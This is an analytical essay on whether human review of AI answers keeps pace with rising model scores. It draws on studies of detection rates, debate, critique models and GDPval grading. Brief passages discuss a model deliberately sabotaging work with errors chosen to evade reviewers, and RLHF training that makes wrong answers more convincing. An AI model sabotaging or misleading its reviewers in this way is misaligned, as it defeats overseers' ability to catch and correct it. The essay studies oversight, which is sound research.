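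Reviewers usually can't check a GPQA answer by running it, as they can with code or a Lean proof. If a model answers that the chemist's compounds "on top of each other" have similar polarities, it can add an explanation, but a reviewer who has never used chromatography may find an explanation of a wrong option just as convincing. The question about the lifetimes of two quantum states is a little easier to check, because a reviewer who knows which formula applies can redo the calculation in a minute. Step 2 of the argument is therefore close to true for much of GPQA, but clearly false for mathematics in Lean.

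### How many errors get through

Even where step 2 holds, worse judges do not always mean more harm. Suppose a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly, and its reviewers recognise a share *d* of its wrong answers, which is the detection rate. The share of all its answers that are wrong and unnoticed is

(1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*)

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA in 2023. If reviewers had caught half its errors, 30.5% of its answers (0.61 × 0.5) would have been wrong and unnoticed. If a model scores 95% and reviewers catch only a fifth of its errors, 4% of its answers (0.05 × 0.8) are wrong and unnoticed.

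The table gives these two cases and two others per 1,000 answers. All the detection rates are invented for illustration. The last column is the accuracy reviewers would calculate if they counted only the errors they caught.

| Accuracy | Detection rate | Wrong answers | Caught | Unnoticed | Accuracy as it looks to reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 50% | 610 | 305 | 305 | 69.5% |
| 95% | 20% | 50 | 10 | 40 | 99.0% |
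| 95% | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 | 97.5% |
| 99% | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The bottom row has the fewest unnoticed errors, even though its reviewers catch none. A model that is right 95% of the time makes only 50 errors per 1,000 answers, so reviewers who missed all of them would still let through far fewer than GPT-4's reviewers did. For someone who wants correct answers to ordinary questions, the share of answers with unnoticed errors is the right measure, and it has probably fallen a great deal since 2023. If oversight only has to keep that share below a fixed level, the oversight gap can shrink while the score gap grows.

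This reasoning assumes that people ask for the same number of answers and that the average error does as much harm as before. Unnoticed errors fall from 305 to 40, a 7.6-fold reduction. If people use the better model eight times as much, more errors go unnoticed in total than before.

Dangerous errors may also not decline as much as ordinary ones. Suppose one in 1,000 answers from each of the 39% and 95% models contains a mistake that could kill someone. If the detection rate falls from 50% to 20%, unnoticed mistakes of this kind rise from 5 to 8 per 10,000 answers. Unnoticed errors of all kinds fall from 3,050 to 400, so a hospital that tracked only the total would see a large improvement even though its patients were in more danger.

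Average accuracy is almost irrelevant to the risk from deliberate errors. A model sabotaging a project could be right 99.9% of the time and make its few errors where they would do the most damage. It would also choose errors its reviewers were unlikely to spot, so a detection rate measured on accidental mistakes would overestimate how often reviewers catch sabotage. Detection matters more for deliberate errors because catching the model once may be enough to get it shut down. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of being caught, the chance that five attempts all go undetected is 3%. If each has a 20% chance of being caught, it is 33%.

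The detection rate also matters when developers train models on reviewers' verdicts, because the training rewards the model for each error a reviewer approves. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, warn that such training can pass people's errors of judgement on to the model and reward behaviour that looks good without being good. A model trained this way could become more accurate while its remaining errors became harder to see.

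Reviewers can't calculate their detection rate from ordinary work, because they don't know which errors they missed. In the table, the reviewers of the 95% model would think it was right 99% of the time. Margondai and colleagues suggest that organisations plant known errors in the work under review and count how many the reviewers find. This would measure *d*, though planted errors probably resemble honest mistakes more than sabotage.

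### Which questions the model gets wrong

A reviewer who knows the answer to a question can notice when the model gets it wrong. Suppose a model scores 90% and an expert scores 70% on the same 100 questions. The expert could know the answers to all ten questions the model missed, or to none of them if the expert's 70 correct answers all fall among the model's 90. If their errors are independent, the expert knows seven of the ten.

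The two averages are consistent with all of these possibilities. Whenever a model scores higher than the expert, it might have correctly answered every question the expert did, so the averages alone cannot show that the expert has anything to contribute. Settling this requires the expert's and the model's results on each question.

Three studies from 2026 compared human and AI judgments. Shi and colleagues collected answers to 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous or whether a model is lying. They compared the most common answer of three online raters with the answer from Anthropic's Sonnet. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, made a similar comparison with GPT-5 mini on 1,586 questions about facts, reasoning and deception, including some from GPQA Diamond. *LLMs learn scientific taste from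 institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared the majority vote of 48 experts with two small, specially trained models on 89 pitches for management research.

If people's and models' errors were independent, the last two columns of this table would match.

| Study | People | AI's accuracy | People's accuracy on all questions | People's accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
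| Shi and colleagues | Lay raters | 65.3% | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Lay raters | 68.9% | 49.9% | about 29% |
| *LLMs learn scientific taste* | Experts | 62.9% | 41.6% | 39.4% |

In both studies of lay raters, people knew the answers to the AI's misses only about 60% as often as they would have if their errors were independent of the AI's. Some questions are hard for everyone. The management experts' errors were nearly independent of the AI's, since they were right on 13 of its 33 misses. With so few misses, the true rate could easily be 15 points higher or lower. Experts who are wrong on most pitches are also of limited use as judges.

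None of these results shows how a chemist would do on a frontier model's chemistry errors. On the GPQA Diamond questions in their test set, Xu and colleagues' lay raters scored 44.3% and GPT-5 mini scored 68.2%. The paper compares the raters' and the model's answers question by question for only 12 of these, chosen because the model was unsure of them. The model missed eight, and the raters' majority answer was right on five of those. Xu and colleagues note that experts might get very different results. The models in all three studies also got roughly a third of the questions wrong. Shi and colleagues excluded any task on which a trial model scored 70% or more, so their figures may not apply to the few errors of a model that scores 96%.

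People's ability to answer some questions that the model gets wrong is useful only if somebody can tell which questions those are. In Shi and colleagues' data, people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions. Always picking the right one of the two would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tried to choose between them by comparing how confident the person and the model were, using 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two alone. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 points with similar rules. On their deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so it could not be used to identify the cases that most needed a human.

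The overlap also depends on how people work. When Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and with reasons, the raters' overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while it rose on the questions Sonnet got right. The researchers did not treat this as a controlled experiment, so the assistance may not explain the whole drop. They suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice, or giving them evidence without the model's verdict.

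### Models that fail together

An organisation could also ask a second model to check the first. This works badly if the two make the same mistakes, and several studies suggest that better models share mistakes more often.

Two models that are each right 95% of the time agree on most questions simply because both are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adjusted for this and still found that models' errors grow more similar as the models become more capable. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined cases where two models were both wrong in three datasets, the largest covering 349 models. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, as did models that shared a developer or a basic design.

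The worst case for a reviewer is when two models give the same wrong answer. If they choose different wrong options, the reviewer at least sees a disagreement. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes every pair of answers on GPQA Diamond in which at least one model is wrong and counts how often both chose the same wrong option.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation *r*, the error of their average forecast has (1 + 2*r*)/3 times the variance of a single forecaster's error. Averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 therefore removes only 15% of the variance, compared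 with 53% for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

A person can therefore be a more useful second opinion than another model of similar accuracy. In Shi and colleagues' study, the error correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between people and a model. Always choosing correctly between the two models' answers would have given 74.9% accuracy, while doing the same with a model and the lay raters would have given 78% to 79%. But people's errors are far from independent of models' errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that they were positively correlated in nearly all its forecasting experiments, and that prompting the model to argue against its own reasoning or to correct for human errors rarely changed this.

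These findings support part of the case that oversight is failing, because they cast doubt on one obvious substitute for human judgement. They don't show whether, as models improve, people can answer fewer of the questions the models get wrong. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same people's answers with those of several generations of models, question by question.

### Where the scale ends

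Step 1 of the argument, that models outscore experts by a growing margin, also has a problem. A GPQA score is the percentage of questions on which a model's answer matches a key written by experts. If the key is perfect, a model that knows as much as the question writers and a model that knows ten times as much both score 100%.

A benchmark written by experts can show that a model outscored the people who took the test, but it can't measure how far the model surpasses the people who wrote it. Even as the score gap grew, it showed only that models were catching up with what some expert already knew.

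The person who wrote each sound GPQA question knew its answer. OpenAI's PhDs missed about 30% of the Diamond questions, but a specialist in the relevant area of physics or chemistry could have explained their mistakes. The model's lead is over individuals answering questions across a whole subject. An organisation with enough money could, in principle, hire the right specialist to check each answer, though it would need to know which answers to send.

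To measure how far a model outperforms every expert, evaluators need a way to judge answers that doesn't depend on expert opinion. They can time two programs, compare a forecast with what happened, or check a proof in Lean. People can use the same methods to check a model's work. The clearest evidence that models have surpassed people therefore comes from work that people can still verify. Forecasts are a partial exception, because the outcome arrives too late for anyone who had to act on the prediction.

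This weakens the argument's first two steps when they are taken together. Where people cannot judge work beyond their own ability, they also cannot measure a model's lead in it, so the growing margin in step 1 comes mostly from tasks for which step 2 is false or for which an expert already had the answer. A hidden gap could still exist. A model might be far better than any economist at designing tax policy, or only sound like it, and no existing score would show which.

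### Is the human-AI gap widening?

Margondai and colleagues reject the statement that "the human-AI gap is widening" as wrong on some measures, hard to prove as stated, or true only under conditions its supporters seldom state. They argue that AI was behind and catching up on METR's time horizons, since professionals routinely carry out far longer tasks than agents could complete. They also cite 2025 results in which people led. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, 62% of 13,405 human attempts succeeded, while leading AI systems scored under 5% when the test was released. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, professional graders rated the best model's work at least as good as the human expert's in just under half of cases.

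They instead make the narrower claim that AI has quickly passed documented expert scores on bounded, well-defined and measurable tasks, while remaining uneven elsewhere. This fits the record better than a single widening gap does. As they expected, some of their examples are now out of date. For instance, agents' time horizons have since passed that of the people METR timed, though METR doubts the human figure.

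Their conclusion also relies more on the disputed ability. They want people to move from producing work to specifying and verifying it. They distinguish deciding what one wants from being able to tell whether one has got it, though both are often called judgement. AI's progress on tests does not obviously threaten people's ability to decide what they want. But the ability to verify may fade without practice, and according to step 2, people lose it when a model outscores them.

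Someone who thinks the oversight gap is widening could reply that test scores don't measure it. Shi and colleagues describe AI systems as producing longer, more complex and more strategically optimised work, and the human reviewer as fast becoming the weak link. On this view, the gap that matters is between how hard the work is to check and how well people can check it, and it can widen even on tasks where AI still does worse than experts. An agent that fails half of its two-day programming tasks may be worse than a good engineer, but its failures are much harder to find than a wrong letter on a multiple-choice test.

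This reply is more convincing than the argument from scores because it does not depend on step 2, but the evidence for it is still thin. Shi and colleagues did not compare successive generations of models, and they acknowledge that their experiments do not establish what would happen with superhuman systems. The several hundred hours that Anthropic's researchers spent on the AES attack fit the reply, but the few hours needed to test the HAWK attack do not. Shi and colleagues propose that AI supply evidence, tests or smaller pieces of work that people can verify, so that people can assess answers they could not have produced. The Lean proof did this for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but nobody has an equivalent for a medical diagnosis or a policy plan.

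## What happened when people had to judge answers rather than produce them?

People who judge AI work catch many of its mistakes but also miss many. When researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, experts caught 44% of them. Non-experts choose the right answer much more often when they can question an unreliable model or hear two advisers argue opposite sides. On professional work without an answer key, two experts agree about 71% of the time on which piece is better. None of these experiments gave the same task to comparable people over several generations of models and counted the errors they caught, so there is no long record for reviewers like the one for model scores.

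### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran an early test of sandwiching in 2022. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained as a helpful assistant. Some questions came from MMLU and others from QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story, so they relied on the model to find the relevant passages.

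| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone. A reviewer who started from the model's best answers would have to correct at least 28% of the wrong ones on MMLU, and 30% on QuALITY, to match the scores of people with the model. The experiment did not measure how often people catch wrong answers, because participants never reviewed a finished answer.

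Participants managed this by questioning the model in ways that did not require them to know the answer. On MMLU, they asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether the model contradicted itself. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation and then searched the story for it.

They were much worse at knowing when they had failed. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the group's combined confidence reached 99%, the highest level allowed, yet 19% of those answers were wrong. The group therefore felt sure of about 16 of its 22 wrong answers. An organisation that sent an expert only the answers the group doubted would have missed most of the errors.

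The groups were also very small, with five people working on each task. The researchers excluded one person from each group who had scored 84% or 89% without help, which was better than the model. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked, although their accuracy barely rose between the first and second halves. Bowman and colleagues did not think simple conversation would be enough to oversee more capable systems. By 2024 GPT-4o scored 88% on MMLU, so close to the estimated expert score that there was hardly any room to repeat the experiment.

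### Two advisers and a human judge

In a debate, an opponent can challenge each claim made to the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested this on QuALITY with human debaters. The judges, who could not read the story and saw only the arguments and short quotations, chose the right answer 84% of the time. They scored 74% under consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for one answer that was right half the time.

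*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges scored 88% after a debate and 60% with neither the story nor any arguments.

These results are encouraging, but the judges lacked only the text of the story. They could have answered most of the questions by reading it, and a debater could settle a point by quoting it. A physicist judging a debate about chromatography might lack the expertise to tell which quotation mattered, even after reading them all.

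Later work used questions on which judges already had opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it after either a debate or a consultancy. Debate helped, and judges who saw one were right 70.1% of the time. This is well below the accuracy of judges on the stories, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the questions and judges were different.

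*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) supports the earlier findings about people. It also tested groups of three to seven judges, who either discussed the case or voted independently. Judges with lower confidence gained more from debate, which makes debate less useful for cases like the MMLU mistakes of 2022, most of which were made with the highest possible confidence.

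### What happens when a model trains on approval?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested how well people can judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people approve of. Participants had between three and ten minutes to judge whether an answer to a QuALITY question or programming problem was correct.

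The training made answers more convincing but not more often correct. The rate at which participants approved wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming problems, so they caught a smaller share of the model's errors.

This is the strongest evidence in the record that oversight can get worse without any change in the score gap. The direct comparison kept the type of question and the time allowed the same, so differences between tasks cannot explain the result. The time limit restricts the conclusion, because a reviewer with a day to test a program might not be fooled. Wen and colleagues also studied much weaker models than those of 2026.

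### How many planted errors do experts catch?

*EduPanel* (2026) directly measured how often experts caught wrong AI ratings. The system it tested uses three AI agents to rate videos of teaching. The researchers replaced some of the system's ratings with wrong ones and asked experts how much they agreed with each rating. An agreement score of two or lower counted as catching the error.

Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of those that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off.

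Even a 10% false-alarm rate is a problem when the model is accurate. If a model is right 95% of the time, reviewers with these two rates who checked 1,000 of its answers would raise 22 justified objections and 95 mistaken ones. About four out of five objections would be wrong, and a manager might reasonably start to ignore them.

The experts also did not act on errors they noticed. They rarely revised their own ratings after seeing the system's, even when the system was right. This independence is partly good for oversight, because reviewers who seldom change their minds are harder to mislead, but they gain little from the system if its correct answers cannot persuade them.

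Graduate-level science is very different from teaching videos, and there is less evidence on how well people judge it. *FindTheFlaws* includes flawed worked solutions to GPQA Diamond questions, among other problems. It reports how well models find the flaws but has no human baseline for Diamond. On its medical questions, almost all the models did better than a clinician at both recognising correct answers and explaining what was wrong with the others. Only one clinician took that test, whereas several had agreed on the reference answers, so a panel might have done better than the models.

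A reviewer can also ask a model to point out flaws. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that a model's written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024), from OpenAI, extended this to computer code. A model trained to write critiques caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone and caught about as many real ones.

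Critiques therefore raise the detection rate, and the human mainly helps by removing false alarms. To do that, the reviewer must tell real flaws from invented ones, which is easier in code, where the reviewer can run a test, than in a diagnosis. Showing people a model's opinion can also mislead them. After seeing Sonnet's candidate answers, Shi and colleagues' lay raters did worse on the questions Sonnet got wrong.

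### Experts reading the working

Benchmarks usually score only the final answer. In 2026, several groups asked experts to read what frontier models had written, and the experts found problems in both directions.

Physicists found that many answers marked wrong were right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined 152 apparent failures on three physics benchmarks built from public sources. Auditors attributed 148 of them to the benchmark or the automatic grader and four to the model. After corrections, scores rose by an average of 46 percentage points across nine combinations of benchmark and model. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%.

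These experts could assess work at the level of the best models when they had the questions, the official answers and time to look into each dispute. But the audit covered only apparent failures, so it cannot show how many wrong answers the experts would have accepted. It measures the opposite mistake, how often a marker rejects good work.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), experts read solutions to difficult questions without knowing which model had written them. They judged that 35.2% took a shortcut in place of sound reasoning, a problem that a marking scheme would miss. The rate was 45.9% in mathematics, 33.0% in chemistry and 26.5% in physics. A right answer reached by a shortcut gives an overseer only weak evidence that the model will get the next question right.

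The researchers then gave the same job to a panel of models: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions, but a judge who never reported a shortcut would have agreed on about 65%. In every subject, the panel missed more shortcuts than it wrongly reported.

How well experts agree depends on what they are judging. In *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering reasoning, pairs of specialists agreed on 97% of verdicts about final answers from five strong models, and on 88% of verdicts about whether a solution had reached a given intermediate step. The benchmark supplies a reference answer, so judging a final answer mostly meant deciding whether two results were the same, which left less room for disagreement than judging steps.

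### When a weaker model plays the human

Many researchers avoid the cost of human studies by having a weak model judge a strong one. The weak model is supposed to behave like a person supervising a superhuman system.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that debate gives a weak judge a better training signal than consultancy or seeing the answer alone. It also summarises the best-known attempt to quantify oversight, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by Engels and colleagues (2025).

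Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. They rate both sides in Elo points, a scale from chess on which the difference in rating *d* predicts the stronger side's expected score:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Models played four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, hiding a flaw in computer code, and a war game. A gap of 400 points means an expected score of 91%. At that gap, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% in the other three. In all four games, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

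This is the only work in the record that directly plots success against a difference in ability, and success falls as the difference grows, as pessimists expect. But it used weak models in place of people, so it supports a claim about human oversight only if weak models fail in the same way people do. The direct comparisons suggest they don't.

A researcher who had tested only the weak models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* would have wrongly concluded that debate was of little use to people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by contrast, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, 8 points more than the people they stood in for. Using a weak model in place of people can therefore make human oversight look either worse or better than it is.

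### Professionals comparing finished work

The largest body of human judgements comes from GDPval, OpenAI's test of work tasks from 44 occupations. For the 220 public tasks, a professional in the relevant occupation reads the request and any reference files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of which was made by a human expert (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Each comparison takes over an hour.

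In the main experiment, each model completed every task three times and three graders assessed each result, which gave almost 2,000 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

The next table shows how often graders rated a model's work as good as or better than the expert's. GPT-4o's figure comes from Storyboard18's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 performance nears human experts across key industries*, and those for GPT-5 and both versions of GPT-5.2 come from Towards AI's *GPT-5.2 Arrives with a Breakthrough on GDPVal and long context*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) gives the last two figures. The dates are release dates.

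| Date | Model | Wins or ties against the expert |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 13.7% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.8% |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The share of wins or ties rose sixfold in two years and passed 50% by December 2025. At 50%, a model still loses more comparisons than it wins, because ties count in its favour. Margondai and colleagues, who knew only the 2025 results, consider the trend sound but the level doubtful, partly because the graders agreed so imperfectly.

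Presentation seems to affect the verdicts. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text, 46% on PDFs and 48% on slides. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that formats vary by occupation, so the kind of work may explain part of the difference. They also prompted GPT-5 to check its layout and avoid unnecessary text, which raised its win rate by 5 points. Graders were right to penalise broken slides, but an overseer who is impressed by neat slides may check the numbers on them less carefully.

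Winning work could also be wrong, because graders only chose the better of two pieces and both could contain the same mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to assess the work on which GPT-5 had lost. They rated roughly 29% of these failures as either bad or catastrophic. About 3% of the failures were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so catastrophic failures would make up almost 2% of all its work. The experts did not look for catastrophic mistakes in the winning work, where a reviewer would be least likely to look.

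### The price of checking

GDPval is one of the few sources that recorded how long judging took. Professionals spent an average of 109 minutes reviewing a model's work, about 27% of the 404 minutes they estimated for doing the task.

Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task personally if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

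*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the time for a person to do the task and *w* the model's win rate. For GPT-5, with a win rate of 39%, this comes to about 360 minutes, 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. With GPT-4o, reviewing the work and usually having to redo it took longer than doing the task unaided.

Since *M* is only a few minutes, using the model saves time once *w* exceeds *R*/*H*, or about 27%. At GPT-5.5's rate of 84.9%, which counts ties as good enough, the expected time would fall to roughly 170 minutes, almost two-thirds of it spent on review.

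That last estimate assumes review still takes 109 minutes. The calculation uses the same average review time for every model, so it cannot show whether better work takes longer to check. It also assumes the reviewer's verdict is right, so wrongly accepting bad work counts as saving time. The paper acknowledges that the calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

### What does 71% agreement mean?

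For each piece of model work, a grader's verdict counts as 1 if the model wins, 0.5 if it ties and 0 if it loses. Agreement between two graders is one minus the difference between their verdicts. Agreement averaged 71%, so if ties are ignored, a second professional would disagree with the first on about three comparisons in ten.

A simple model shows how reliable that makes each grader. Suppose one piece of work really is better and each grader independently recognises it with probability *q*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

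*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.71

which gives a *q* of about 82%. A single grader would pick the worse piece almost one time in five. A majority of three would be right about 92% of the time, so hiring more reviewers would help if their mistakes really were independent.

It is too simple to model graders as equally reliable on every comparison. If they were right 82% of the time regardless of the difference in quality, an AI system that always deserved to lose would score 18%, but GPT-4o scored only 13.7%. Graders must therefore have been more reliable when the difference was large and less reliable when it was small, as it was for the best AI systems of 2025.

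Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most on the weakest models. Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic, so not all of it is evidence that people lose the ability to judge as models improve. In GPT-4o's case, two graders who ignored the work and each picked the human's at random 86.3% of the time would agree on 76% of comparisons. For Claude Opus 4.1, which had nearly even results, graders choosing at random would agree on only 50%. With GPT-5.5's score of 84.9%, they would agree on 74%. Agreement could therefore fall and then rise again without any change in the graders' skill.

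When the graders are also the overseers, why they disagree matters more than how often. Two lawyers may prefer different drafts because one values brevity and the other caution. Both drafts are acceptable, so little is lost if either lawyer approves one. But if one lawyer notices that a draft cites the wrong clause and the other approves it, the second lawyer has missed a serious mistake, and a firm that relies on one reviewer might miss it too. GDPval's agreement rate combines both kinds of disagreement.

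High agreement between reviewers would not show that they can detect flaws either, because they would also agree if a flaw were so hard to see that both missed it. *EduPanel* could distinguish detecting flaws from differences in taste because its researchers knew which ratings they had altered. Nobody has reported a similar test on GDPval's tasks.

### Models take over the grading

By mid-2026, published results on these tasks increasingly came from AI judges. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes Artificial Analysis's version, in which a panel of three frontier models compares the work and about 1,000 Elo represents a human expert. OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports a score of 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol on this version. The table of professional tasks in OpenAI's later announcement of GPT-6 Astra has no GDPval score of either kind.

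The Elo formula turns these ratings into expected scores against a human expert, which can be compared with the shares of wins or ties OpenAI published in April.

| Model | Rating from AI judges | Expected score against an expert | Wins or ties published in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 962 | 45% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,494 | 95% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,748 | 99% | – |

The AI judges rank GPT-5.5 further above the expert than the April figures do, and they rank Gemini below the expert, while the April figures rank it above. Differences in the software around the models could explain part of this, and the human reference is only approximate. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's figure comes from other models' judgments, so it can't be read on the April scale, where it would mean that the model almost never loses to a professional.

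Agreement among judges does not show that their verdicts are right. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with human graders 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which human graders agreed with each other, but it agreed with them less often on work by capable OpenAI models. *GDPval* links this to evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) found that three small models from different developers gave the same verdict on GDPval tasks 72% to 77% of the time. They may agree because they are right, or because models tend to make the same mistakes.

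Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* anchors the scale for the current version, GDPval-AA v2.1, by setting the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. This makes sense for ranking models, but the scale is no longer tied directly to human work, and no professional has to read the results.

### Has anyone repeated the test?

GDPval comes closest to a time series of human judgement because it covers several model generations with the same judging task and the same kind of judge. Professionals compared the work of seven models, released over about 15 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5, on the same 220 tasks. The tasks have no answer key, so the results show which work the professionals preferred and how often they agreed, but not how many mistakes they noticed.

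The experiments with right answers each cover a narrow range of models. Bowman and colleagues used one model, and *EduPanel* tested experts on one system. Wen and colleagues compared the same model before and after training, which isolates the effect of that training but not of greater ability. The experts who audited physics answers looked at several frontier models, but the answers they checked were apparent failures.

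None of these studies repeats a judging task with known answers and comparable people over several generations of models, and combining their results does not fill that gap. The 2022 participants did as well as a reviewer who corrected at least 28% of a model's wrong answers on MMLU, and the 2026 experts caught 44% of planted errors in ratings of teaching videos. We can't conclude from these figures that people became better at overseeing AI, because the judges, tasks and kinds of error were all different.
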